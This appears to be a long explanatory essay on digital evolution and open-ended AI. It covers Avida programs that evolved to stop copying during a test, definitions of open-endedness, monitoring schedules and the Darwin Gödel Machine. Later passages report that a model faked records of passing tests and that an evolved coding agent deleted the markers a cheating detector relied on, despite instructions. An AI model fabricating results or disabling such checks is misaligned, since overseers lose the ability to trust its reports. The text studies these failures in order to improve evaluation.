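*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes these programs as "playing dead", but they did not need an aim, or any representation of a test, for this to happen. An invented example shows one possible route:

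| Program | Time per copy in the main population | Time per copy in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 ticks | 100 ticks | |
| Mutant A | 90 ticks | 90 ticks | Deleted |
| Mutant B | 100 ticks | Never copies | Kept |
| Mutant C, a descendant of B | 90 ticks | Never copies | Kept |

1. Mutant A is faster everywhere. The test reveals this, and the system deletes it.
2. Mutant B stops when it receives the test's numbers. These almost never turn up in the main population, so stopping costs B nothing there. B is not faster than its parent in the test, so the system keeps it.
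3. Mutant C has the same improvement as A. But it inherits B's stopping code and never copies in the test, so the system keeps it too.
4. In the main population, C's line doubles every 90 ticks and the original line every 100. After 9,000 ticks, C's line has grown about a thousand times as much.

The test determined which mutants survived, and competition in the main population determined which survivors spread. Together they favoured programs that copied themselves slowly in the test and quickly in the main population. The stopping code did not itself help programs copy, but it spread because it protected the mutations that made copying faster.

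Ofria changed the test so that its inputs varied in the same random way as those in the main population. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Some programs evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of not performing it during the test. Because the system tested only new mutants, a program that passed once could leave any number of exact copies without another test.

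Repeating the test would have reduced the problem but not removed it. Ten independent trials would catch all but about one in 1,000 programs that perform the task half the time. But a program that performs it one time in ten would escape detection in all ten trials about 35 per cent of the time, and would still have a small advantage afterwards.

The fix that finally worked was to track copying rates along each lineage during the run and remove any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. With no separate test environment, a program could no longer survive by copying slowly in the test and quickly elsewhere.

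Ofria had described the same set-up to a journalist years before the collection appeared, saying, "You'd think that would turn off any further adaptation" (Discover, 2005). This makes it less likely that the story was exaggerated later. But the collection does not report how many runs Ofria did or how much copying rates rose, so the case shows how a test can fail in this way, but not how often.

### How often evolution surprises researchers

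The accounts are good evidence that evolved behaviour has surprised experts. The organisers define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, and the experimenters know best what they expected. Some of the results look obvious now, but the organisers rightly warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened.

They go further in their conclusion and call surprise "common, rather than a rare exception". This can't be inferred from the collection, because the organisers asked for surprising stories, published about a third of those submitted, and didn't invite anyone to send in runs that went as expected. How common surprises are depends on how many experiments were run, and the EQU experiments in Avida alone took 460 runs. The collection would look the same whether the 90 submissions came from 1,000 experiments,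 which would make surprises common, or from a million, which would make them rare. Researchers also often fix a loophole and move on, so there must be many surprises that nobody submitted, and the total number is unknown.

The organisers suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised. That would be an improvement, but it would rely on memory. A stronger study would ask researchers to write down a forecast before each experiment and would then count every result, including the unsurprising ones.

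Behaviour can surprise developers and still be consistent between runs. In NERO, a video game with evolving robots, players built walls so that the robots would learn to go round them. Instead, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls because of a little-known bug in the game's software. The first case surprised the developers, but after that they could have predicted the next one, as with Tierra's parasites. Experienced researchers reportedly develop better intuitions about evolution, though it still surprises them.

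A surprising result can make evolution easier to predict. Ofria repeated the EQU experiment with a limited supply of the numbers that the programs process, which allowed several kinds of organism to coexist. According to Discover, EQU then evolved in every run, up from just under half, and took a fifth of the time. Ofria was astonished and checked the result repeatedly, but anyone who knew about it could predict the next run with much more confidence.

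### Results that match biology

Other evolved results resemble living things closely enough that a biologist might have predicted them. Some of Cheney's soft robots evolved pairs of opposing muscles, like the biceps and triceps, and crawled like inchworms. Others used stiff, bone-like material to support long, thin limbs and moved roughly like a galloping horse.

Avida programs sometimes doubled their whole genome, as living organisms occasionally do, although nobody had designed Avida to do this. A program normally copies one instruction, checks whether it was the last in its genome, and repeats. In some programs, a mutation had added a second copying instruction to this loop, so the check came only after every two instructions. A program of 51 instructions would then check after copying 50 and again after 52, missing the end of its genome. It would make a second complete copy and stop at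 102.

A system called Aevol reproduced Drake's rule, which states that microbes with higher mutation rates have proportionally smaller genomes. Existing theory predicted this for the parts of a genome that contain genes, but in Aevol the rest of the genome shrank as well, which no model had predicted. The discovery eventually led to a mathematical model of genome size that could explain the result.

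These examples have the same weakness as the stories of loopholes. People noticed the likeness to biology afterwards and submitted the most striking cases, so the examples cannot show how often digital evolution resembles biological evolution. The experiments described in Discover are better evidence because the researchers varied the conditions or repeated the runs. When the Avida team changed the supply of resources, one kind of organism survived at low levels, three or four coexisted at intermediate levels, and one took over again at high levels. Ecologists have found a similar pattern in habitats from grasslands to Arctic tundra. Each time Evan Dorn, then at Caltech, repeated his experiment, the evolving populations changed the relative numbers of different instructions in their world in the same distinctive way.

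With such regularities, researchers can forecast general patterns, such as how many kinds of organism will coexist. Ofria could not have used them to predict that his programs would stop copying themselves when given particular numbers, because that behaviour depended on a detail of his test.

### Why a test used for selection stops being independent

Suppose 100 of 10,000 new mutants copy faster than their parents in the main population, and a test identifies 99 of them, which makes it an excellent measurement. If a researcher deletes those 99, the only fast mutant left is the one the test missed, and it will spread. The test will then detect none of the fast programs in the population, although the test itself has not changed.

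To learn how evolved agents really behave, a developer needs measurements that aren't used to choose which agents to copy. The extra examples in Ferguson and Lalejini's number-labelling task were such a check. A check like this becomes less reliable if the developer discards every agent that fails it and breeds from the rest, because it is then part of selection too.

An independent check should also change the conditions. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly, but only at the temperatures in the laboratory, and it depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. More trials on the same chip in the same room would not have exposed either problem. Regularly watching what evolved agents do can also help, as the organisers of the collection recommend.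 Krcah discovered this way that the highest-scoring jumpers were not jumping.

Current language models often suspect that they are being tested. In one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 per cent of runs (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling AI agents they were in a test did not significantly change their success rate, but telling them what the test was meant to measure did. Ofria's experiment shows that agents can come to behave differently in a test without suspecting that they are being tested. It does not explain the behaviour of these language models, which developers trained instead of evolving in a population.

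## Defining open-endedness by what an observer can predict

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper by Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines open-endedness relative to what an observer can predict. A system is open-ended for an observer if its outputs keep getting harder to predict from what the observer has seen so far, but seeing more of them always improves the predictions. The definition can be applied to any process that produces a sequence of outputs, whether or not it involves evolution.

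### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues call the outputs "artifacts". An artifact could be a program, a way of playing a game or a scientific paper. Their notation is as follows:

- *X*<sub>*T*</sub> is the artifact that the system produces at time *T*.
- *t* is the time up to which the observer has watched.
- ℓ(*t*, *T*) is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the observer's forecast of *X*<sub>*T*</sub> is when made at time *t*.
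- E[…] is the average over the system's randomness, as if the observer could watch many identical copies.

An open-ended system meets two conditions:

- **Novelty:** for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- **Learnability:** for every *T* and all *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

The novelty condition requires that, for any future artifact, some later artifact is harder to predict from the same record of observations. The learnability condition requires that the observer's prediction of any given artifact must improve as that record grows.

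A random walk meets both conditions. A marker starts at zero, and at each tick a coin toss moves it one step up or down. The best forecast of its future position is its current position. The expected squared error grows by 1 with each toss, so a forecast made at time *t* for time *T* has an error of *T* − *t*. A forecast made at time 10 has an error of 10 for time 20 and 100 for time 110. If the observer waits until time 100 to forecast time 110, the error is only 10.

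The table compares it with three other processes:

| Process | Error from time 10 for time 20 | From 10 for 110 | From 100 for 110 | Novel? | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 10 | 100 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating cycle, already seen in full | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Steady noise | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.01 | No | Yes |
| Noise that gets louder | 20 | 110 | 110 | Yes | No |

The steady noise has a variance of 1 and an average the observer must estimate. More data improves the estimate, but distant values are no harder to predict than near ones. The louder noise has a known average and a variance of *T* at time *T*, so later values are harder to predict, and past observations don't help. Hughes and colleagues make the same point with a television: static stops being novel once the observer has learned its pattern, while a television that keeps jumping to arbitrary new channels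 is not learnable.

This definition improves on those that require only endless novelty, which pure noise can satisfy. Researchers can also test its conditions by experiment once they fix an observer and a loss. They don't have to list in advance which components to count, as they must when measuring evolutionary activity.

### What the definition lets in

The random walk qualifies as open-ended even though it has no selection, no adaptation and only one kind of event. The observer keeps finding out where the marker is but learns nothing more about how it moves, so a forecast ten ticks ahead has an error of 10 both at the start and after a million ticks. The learnability condition is met whether forecasts improve because the observer understands the process better or only because the event is closer in time.

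Even a process that only fluctuates around a fixed value can meet the definition. Suppose a thermostat removes a tenth of any deviation from the set temperature each minute, while draughts add a random change with a variance of 1. The expected squared error is about 4.6 for a forecast ten minutes ahead, and it rises towards a limit of about 5.3 for longer forecasts without ever reaching it. There is always a later temperature that is slightly harder to predict, and waiting longer before forecasting a given temperature always reduces the expected error, so the room counts as open-ended. Requiring the error to grow without bound would exclude the room but not the random walk.

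Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the loss used to score the observer's predictions. If the observer of the random walk is scored only on whether the marker's position is odd or even, the walk is not open-ended, because the position alternates between the two and every forecast is correct. The walk is also not open-ended for an observer who knows the random seed used to generate the coin tosses.

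Hughes and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer. One of their examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which kept finding strategies that were new to human experts but that the experts could learn from. An observer who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in it, and an average player would eventually be unable to follow it. To prevent cheating, they require the observer to choose the loss without knowing the system. They also treat that choice as defining what is interesting, which moves the problem of definition from the system to the observer but does not solve it. Kumar and colleagues do the same in ASAL, which uses an image model in place of a human observer.

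A system can also be open-ended for a limited time. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, showed new abilities for about a month before novelty began to level off. Open-endedness can also end when the observer forgets. Someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles will eventually forget the earlier ones, and after that a longer record stops improving their forecasts. For practical use, Hughes and colleagues suggest the weaker condition that a longer record is unlikely to make the forecast worse.

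*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) applies the definition to a system that trains an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, for example in a cooking game. A generator produces partners that the agent handles badly, and the agent then practises with them. The agent is the observer and the partners are the artifacts. The loss is "regret", the number of points the team loses because the partner is playing with this agent instead of an ideal teammate.

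Wang and colleagues argue that novelty holds by construction because the generator searches for partners that increase regret, but this search can fail. In one kitchen layout, regret stayed below zero after the eighth round, meaning the agent did better with the new partners than teammates trained specifically for those partners did. As evidence of learnability, they cite the agent's rising scores with test partners it had not met. This is reasonable evidence of learning, although the learnability condition concerns partners that the generator will produce later.

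*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* objects that a system can be novel and learnable without becoming more capable. It proposes measuring the least information about an environment that an agent needs to reach a given average reward, and calls the environment open-ended if some agent can keep this quantity growing in proportion to time. A choice between eight levers is not open-ended, however large the prizes, because three bits are enough to specify the best lever. An endless row of switches is open-ended if each switch adds or subtracts its own unknown amount, since the agent can always gain by identifying more of the helpful ones. The definition excludes a random walk because it offers no reward to improve. So far the definition covers only simple choice problems. It also measures how much the agent usefully learns, whereas a monitor needs to know how well an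 outside observer can predict the agent.

### Does novelty make a system unsafe?

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt the observer-based definition and argue that open-ended AI defined this way is inherently unpredictable. Whatever an observer knows now, some later artifact will be harder to predict. Some artifacts could be dangerous, such as a discovery that helps someone make a biological weapon, and the observer cannot tell in advance which ones will appear. A safety certificate issued today may therefore not cover what the system produces later.

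They write the estimated risk of a future artifact *A*<sub>*t*′</sub> as

*R*<sub>*t*</sub>(*A*<sub>*t*′</sub>) = E[*h*(*A*<sub>*t*′</sub>) | *M*<sub>*t*</sub>]

where *h* is the harm the artifact does and *M*<sub>*t*</sub> is the observer's predictive model at time *t*. The artifact is acceptably safe if this risk is no higher than a threshold ε. Certification fails if the risk is acceptable for one artifact but exceeds ε for a later one.

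In the random walk, suppose harm occurs whenever the marker is at 20 or above, and the acceptable risk is 1 per cent. At time 10 the marker is at zero. It cannot reach 20 by time 20, so the risk at that time is zero, but it has about a 3 per cent chance of being at 20 or above at time 110. A certificate issued at time 10 is therefore valid for time 20 but not for time 110.

However, the observer can work this out at time 10. Both risks in the formula are estimated from the same knowledge, so the formula describes a certificate that is known in advance to expire, in this case shortly before time 80. The more dangerous failure is a harmful outcome for which the observer's model has no category. This is plausible in a system that keeps producing new kinds of things, but the novelty condition does not imply it, as the random walk shows.

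Sheth and colleagues also assume that a higher loss means the observer considered an artifact less probable, and then apply this to averages, where it can fail. Suppose the observer always gives one artifact a probability of 0.3, and gives a second either 0.9 or 0.05 with equal chance. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the second artifact has the higher average loss (1.55 against 1.20) but also the higher average probability (0.475 against 0.3). Stating the argument in terms of loss alone would avoid this problem.

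A more serious objection is that unpredictability and harm are different properties. A program that draws ever stranger patterns on an isolated screen may be very hard to predict and do no damage, while a familiar computer virus is harmful even though it is predictable. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they say that novelty and learnability alone do not imply misalignment, because judging alignment also requires an account of human values. They contrast open-ended systems with ones that pursue a fixed reward, which gives an observer some basis for prediction. That basis can be weak, as Sims found when he rewarded speed and got towers that fell over.

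Their argument also makes little use of learnability, the more reassuring half of the definition. If the observer checks the walk at time 100 and finds the marker at 4, it cannot reach 20 in the next ten ticks, so the observer can safely renew the certificate until time 110. If the marker is at 14, the risk at time 110 is about 5 per cent, and the observer knows not to renew. An observer who keeps watching can therefore issue a series of short certificates even though no long one would be justified. Undecidability is a different problem because it concerns what will ever happen.

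But learnability is an assumption about the future, and observing a system so far cannot prove that it will stay learnable. Hughes and colleagues point out that a system whose artifacts become too complex for people to understand stops being learnable, and so stops being open-ended for them. It may still keep producing artifacts, so people lose the reassurance of learnability when they most need it.

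### How fast a monitor must update

For monitoring, the important quantity is the error at a fixed distance ahead, such as the ten ticks until the next check. The definition does not restrict how this error changes over time. The three random walks in the table below differ only in step size, and all three meet both conditions.

| Variance of the step at time *s* | Error ten ticks ahead, at time 10 | Error ten ticks ahead, at time 100 | Checks needed to keep the error at 25 or less |
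|---|---|---|---|
| *s* (growing steps) | 155 | 1,055 | More and more often; impossible from time 25 |
| 1 (constant steps) | 10 | 10 | Every 25 ticks |
| 100/*s* (shrinking steps) | 67 | 9.5 | After 28 ticks at time 100, after 284 at time 1,000 |

If the steps grow, even a forecast one tick ahead eventually exceeds the limit, so no schedule of checks is fast enough. The monitor can check less and less often if the steps shrink. A developer therefore can't work out how fast monitoring has to be just from knowing that a system is open-ended, and has to measure how quickly short-range forecasts go wrong and whether that is getting worse.

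Wang and colleagues report something close to this measurement. In each round they froze the agent while the generator looked for difficult new partners. In most tasks the highest regret the generator achieved fell over successive rounds, so the agent was catching up, at least with partners one round ahead. A safety monitor would need the same kind of record for its own forecasts.

Checking also takes time. If a check takes 40 ticks, every forecast starts from information that is 40 ticks old, and with constant steps the error can never be below 40. To reduce that minimum, the developer must examine the system faster, slow it down or pause it during each check, since checking more often has no effect on it.

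Sheth and colleagues recommend continuous evaluation, oversight that evolves alongside the system, and budgets that limit how much successive artifacts may differ. In the random walk, such a budget would limit the size of the steps. They also describe an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must make the third worse. They offer no proof, and the constant-step walk suggests that something is missing:

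error just before a check = variance per step × steps per hour × hours between checks

With a variance of 1, 100 steps an hour and a check every 15 minutes, the error reaches 25. Doubling the speed doubles the error to 50, but checking twice as often brings it back to 25. The trade-off is unavoidable only when the developer has no spare capacity for oversight, which may well be usual when people check artifacts that machines produce.

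### Control and creativity

A monitor can only report where a system is going. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether anyone can steer an open-ended search without destroying the creativity that makes it useful. They compare its designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but does not choose the products. They distinguish between:

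- the **ideal objective**, which is what the experimenter really wants, including the absence of harm;
- the **explicit incentives**, which are what the search rewards;
- the **agent incentives**, which are what the resulting agents pursue if they can themselves learn.

In an ordinary engineering problem, the explicit incentive usually follows directly from the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the incentive is often a guess about what will lead to good results. Biological evolution selected for survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who can do mathematics and make music, which have no obvious connection with either.

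People also do not pursue survival and reproduction directly. They have desires, such as hunger and sexual desire, that used to promote both, but they now use birth control and overeat until they are ill. Ecoffet and colleagues see this gap between what people want and what evolution selected for as a safety problem, but also as the source of nearly everything of moral worth, because it lets people pursue justice or art at some cost to reproduction. This should not reassure a developer much, because an agent free to depart from the incentives that shaped it could depart in a bad direction as easily as in a good one.

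The evidence from biology is mixed. People bred wolves into dogs, and a Russian experiment produced tame foxes within 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia damaged its ecosystems without solving the problem they were brought in for. Ecoffet and colleagues draw few firm conclusions and mostly propose experiments. One, a form of replay experiment, would measure how far copies of a search diverge.

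Another proposal, "selective discovery", addresses the tension by aiming to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying a harmful one. A simple version would collect different ways for a robot to move around a room, but would fail if it ever tested one that hit a wall. The search would have to recognise a dangerous behaviour before trying it, which is hardest for the behaviours that differ most from earlier ones. Testing in a simulator avoids real damage, but the results may not hold in the real world. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring this problem without real-world tests, by evolving agents in a crude simulator and testing them in a more accurate one.

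### Steering towards what people find interesting

One way to guide a search without fixing its end point is to control the tasks it works on. POET, a system from 2019, evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them. It looks for courses that challenge its current agents and regularly tries agents from one course on another. Some agents learned to cross courses that direct training could not solve, because they built on skills learned on other courses. But POET can vary only the features its designers gave the courses, so it will run out of new challenges once its agents can cross every course those features allow.

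Allowing a wider range of tasks creates the opposite problem, because most of the tasks an agent could learn are pointless. A household robot could endlessly learn slightly different ways to arrange the cutlery. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) proposed asking a language model which tasks are worth learning, on the grounds that such models are trained on a great deal of text about what people find interesting or dull.

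OMNI first gives each task a weight based on how fast the agent's success rate is changing, which favours tasks that are neither mastered nor too hard. Given what the agent can already do, a language model then labels the remaining tasks as interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 and chooses practice tasks in proportion to their weights.

The researchers tested this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring repeats, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. If the agent were improving equally fast at all the interesting and boring tasks, the boring ones would take up 86 per cent of its practice without the language model and 0.6 per cent with it.

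The table gives the typical number of tasks that agents learned in ten runs, counting a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least a fifth of the time:

| How the system chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | All tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and interest | 14 | 82 |

OMNI's agents even learned more of the boring tasks, presumably because an agent that is good at collecting one piece of wood can usually collect several. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, the corresponding totals were 1, 4 and 8. The language model's choices worked almost as well as a perfect filter.

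"Perfect" here means matching the researchers' earlier decisions about which tasks were boring. In Crafter, the boring tasks were repeats of other tasks and, in further tests, combinations or rewordings of them. The experiments therefore show that a language model can recognise near-duplicates and that removing them speeds up learning, but they are weaker evidence that the model can recognise a promising new direction.

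*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed list of tasks. A language model describes a new task for a simulated robot, then writes the code for the environment, the reward and a test of success. A second check rejects tasks too similar to earlier ones. If the robot learns the task, the task and its trained controller join an archive that later tasks build on. If the robot fails, the system tries to make the task easier and eventually records it as a failure.

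In a run of 200 rounds that skipped the training and assumed every task was solvable, the tasks ranged from crossing bridges and kicking balls to delivering objects and operating levers. In one of five shorter runs with real training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed six. The system adapted to the failures. For example, after the robot could not push a box onto a moving platform, the system left the pushing out of later platform tasks. The number of new, solved and interesting tasks kept rising for as long as the researchers could afford to continue, and rose faster than in versions without the archive or the interest checks. But a language model decided which tasks counted as interesting, so the measure favours a system that uses similar judgements to choose its tasks.

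Faldor and colleagues argue that the robot is less likely to exploit the success test than the reward, because it does not learn from the test. This underestimates the test's influence, because training on a later task can start from a controller that passed the test by a trick. When 50 people judged whether robots had completed their tasks, they agreed with the automatic test 72.7 per cent of the time, so the test could be making many such mistakes.

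These systems address the need for creativity better than the need for control. They keep a search away from trivial tasks, but none of these experiments tested whether they could also keep it away from harmful ones, which may be both learnable and interesting.

### Whether a model can judge what is new

Using a language model as the judge assumes that people broadly agree about what is interesting and that the model has learned their view. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tested both assumptions on Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. It compared theorems that people had singled out with theorems they had not. A theorem counted as singled out if people had named it, listed it as a main result or included it in a curated list.

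A single set of preferences, based on features such as the lengths of the statement and proof, kept between 91 and 99 per cent of the predictive signal for each way mathematicians single out theorems, so their choices have a lot in common. A language model that saw only the statements ranked a main result above an ordinary theorem in 76 per cent of pairs, against 50 per cent for guessing. Using the simple features instead gave 78 per cent, and combining the two gave 81 per cent.

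With the proofs also in its input, the model outperformed the features only on the curated lists. Gangloff attributes this advantage to the model's information about which results mathematicians already teach and survey. That information is of little use for judging a new discovery, which mathematicians have not yet taught or surveyed.

Other work suggests that a judge that does well on familiar material may not do well on unfamiliar material. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared how people and language models rate mathematics problems. The models that agreed most with people about human-written problems were not reliably the ones that agreed most about problems written by language models. The tasks in an open-ended system are largely machine-made, so a developer should test the judge on such tasks. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) adds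 that the things a person would want to learn next may not help an artificial learner, which starts with different knowledge and learns differently.

Cao and Yang (2026) identify a deeper limit, the "verifier gap", in *Beyond Fixed Representations*. The value of a new concept, such as entropy in physics, may become clear only through later problems that nobody could state without it. A judge with fixed standards could reject the concept before then. Cao and Yang conclude that the standards must evolve with the system.

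This would leave more room for creativity but make control harder. If a judge revises its standards using the system's own outputs, a rising score could mean that the outputs have improved or that the standards have dropped. To tell the difference, a developer would need an independent set of cases that people have already judged. People would also have to keep adding to that set, because old cases cannot show how the judge handles new kinds of output.

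## The Darwin Gödel Machine and other coding agents that rewrite themselves

Coding benchmarks use hidden tests to check whether a program works, so they don't need a judge of what is interesting. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses such benchmarks to evolve coding agents, which are programs that read a software project and edit it to fix a fault or add a feature. An agent's own source code is also a software project, so the agent can edit that too.

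The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003 for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for realistic AI systems. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore let agents make unproven changes to themselves and measured the results. Zhang, who led the project with Hu, had earlier led the work on OMNI.

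### One cycle of the algorithm

Each agent consists of a language model, which stays the same throughout a run, and the Python code around it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the scaffold. It contains the model's instructions, tools and working routine, and changing it is usually faster than changing the model and easier to undo. The first agent had a deliberately simple scaffold with two tools. One ran commands, and the other could show or overwrite only whole files.

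The system stores agents in an archive, which begins with this one agent, and repeats four steps:

1. **Choose a parent** from the archive at random, with odds that favour high scores and few children.
2. **Propose a change.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It then describes one general improvement, in the form of a request to a programmer.
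3. **Make the change.** The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, and the copy becomes its child.
4. **Test the child** on 10 tasks and, if it passes this stage, on 50 more. The child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a software project.

A child doesn't have to beat its parent, or even match it. Its own chance of becoming a parent depends on a weight:

*w* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(*α* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

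Here *α* is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. Dividing an agent's weight by the total for the archive gives its chance of selection. The system skips agents with a perfect score. An archive of three might look like this:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20% | 4 | 0.009 | 2% |
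| Newest agent | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 67% |
| Best agent | 50% | 3 | 0.125 | 31% |

The newest agent is more than twice as likely as the best one to become the next parent, because it has no children yet.

Evolution can change anything in the scaffold, including the tools an agent uses to edit code, but not the language models, the benchmark, the rules of the archive or the instructions to o1. In Taylor's terms, selection is extrinsic, but variation is partly intrinsic because each agent writes its children's code. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at editing itself.

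### Gains, comparisons and cost

The researchers ran the system for 80 iterations, with one new agent in each, on two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. Polyglot has shorter exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions with one ingredient missing:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before evolution | 20.0% | 14.0% |
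| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The best agent scored 30.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 38 per cent on the sample. The first agent did about equally well on both (14.2 per cent on the full set and 14.0 on the sample), so the sample wasn't easier. The best agent's extra points on the sample probably came from picking the highest of many noisy scores, or from changes that happened to suit those tasks.

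The archive let the system return to an older agent or keep building on a weak one. Without it there was almost no progress, because one bad change held back every later agent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their own parents. The benefit of self-modification is less certain. It added 11 points on SWE-bench, but that figure comes from one run of each version, and even on 200 tasks a score of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

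The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, probably mostly for testing. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. At that rate, testing the 41 new agents (51 per cent) that could still edit code would cost about $14,000. Testing one agent on 60 Polyglot tasks cost $5.

### Changes that people could read

Sakana AI developed the system with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. The company's account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, lists the main changes on SWE-bench. Agents evolved better ways to view and edit files. They also began to check their proposed fixes, produce several solutions and rank them, and keep a history of what they had tried and why it had failed.

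One of the most productive changes appeared in agent 24. It replaced whole-file overwriting with a command that swaps one passage of text for another and makes no change if the original passage is missing or occurs more than once. The agent that wrote this command also wrote tests for it, and many later agents built on the result.

A programmer can follow a change like this because it comes with a request in English that explains its purpose, and the archive shows which lines differ from the parent's. Channon had neither for Geb's evolved networks.

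But understanding a change is not enough to predict its effect. Several agents received much the same request for finer editing tools, built them differently and got very different scores. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a tool that helps one model may hinder another, and the code alone doesn't show which will happen.

In Zhang and colleagues' own transfer tests, the gain from an evolved scaffold varied widely. When they ran the first and best agents on SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first scored 19.0 per cent and the best 59.5. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0 and 33.0. On Polyglot, the scaffold that had evolved with o3-mini added only 1.3 points with one Claude model and 1.2 with another, or about three tasks out of 225 in each case. They count all of these results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the Polyglot results barely support that.

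### A perfect score with the problem unsolved

All agents ran in sandboxes, which limit what a program can access, and every execution had a time limit. Agents could modify only their own Python code. The researchers monitored scores and code changes and found no harmful behaviour.

When o1 proposed a change after a failed SWE-bench task, its input included the hidden tests for that task, so it could have suggested building in the answers. Zhang and colleagues checked for this kind of cheating by inspecting logs and changes by hand, and saw no sign of it.

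Cheating did appear in a separate experiment. The language model sometimes wrote a made-up record of a passing test that it had never run. According to Sakana AI, the false record then became part of the text the agent was working from, so the agent continued as if its code had passed. The researchers tried to evolve a scaffold that would prevent this. They added markers to the log of every real tool use and lowered an agent's score if the model's own text imitated the markers.

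After 150 iterations, the second-best agent scored 1.67 out of 2. Its lineage had improved the logging and tried ways to handle the false records, such as deleting them from the output. The top agent scored a perfect 2 after only two changes to the initial agent. It had removed the markers despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector had nothing to find, and the model could still invent results.

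Earlier digital organisms had exploited tests in similar ways. In this experiment, the researchers hid the detector's code from the agents as a precaution, and they report that cheating was more frequent when they didn't. Hiding the code was not enough, because the detector relied on markers produced by code the agents could edit. To get a trustworthy score, a developer has to protect the evidence it depends on as well as the scoring program.

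Sakana AI credits the record of ancestors with exposing the trick. The score alone would have ranked the cheating agent first. Because the archive links each agent to its parent and stores the difference between them, the researchers could trace a suspicious result to the change behind it and read what it did. This depends on someone reading the changes. An archive of a million agents would preserve the evidence equally well, but people could read only a tiny part of it.

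### Scores and descendants

The rule for choosing parents favours high scorers, on the assumption that they will have better descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They used finished runs rather than compute-intensive replay experiments, and compared each agent's score with the best score among its descendants.

They did this for the Darwin Gödel Machine, for a similar system called SICA, and for their own system, which rates an agent by its whole family. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none:

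| System and predictor | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, agent's own score | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| SICA, agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, lineage score | 0.51 | 0.87 |

A correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in how well the best descendant does. The lineage score has only a small lead on SWE-bench here, but giving more weight to agents with more test results raises its correlation to 0.78, compared with 0.44 and 0.29 for the others.

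To calculate the lineage score, Wang and colleagues pool the test results of an agent and all its descendants:

| Agent | Own result | Descendants' results | Lineage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 and 4 of 10 | 13 of 30, or 43% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 8 of 10 | 18 of 30, or 60% |

B is the more promising parent even though A is the better coder. The system then draws a random success rate for each agent from the range that its family's results make plausible, and the agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. Families with few results have a wide range, so their agents can still be chosen. The system also runs its tests one at a time instead of giving every new agent a fixed set. It adds an agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, so 800 tests allow about 55 agents.

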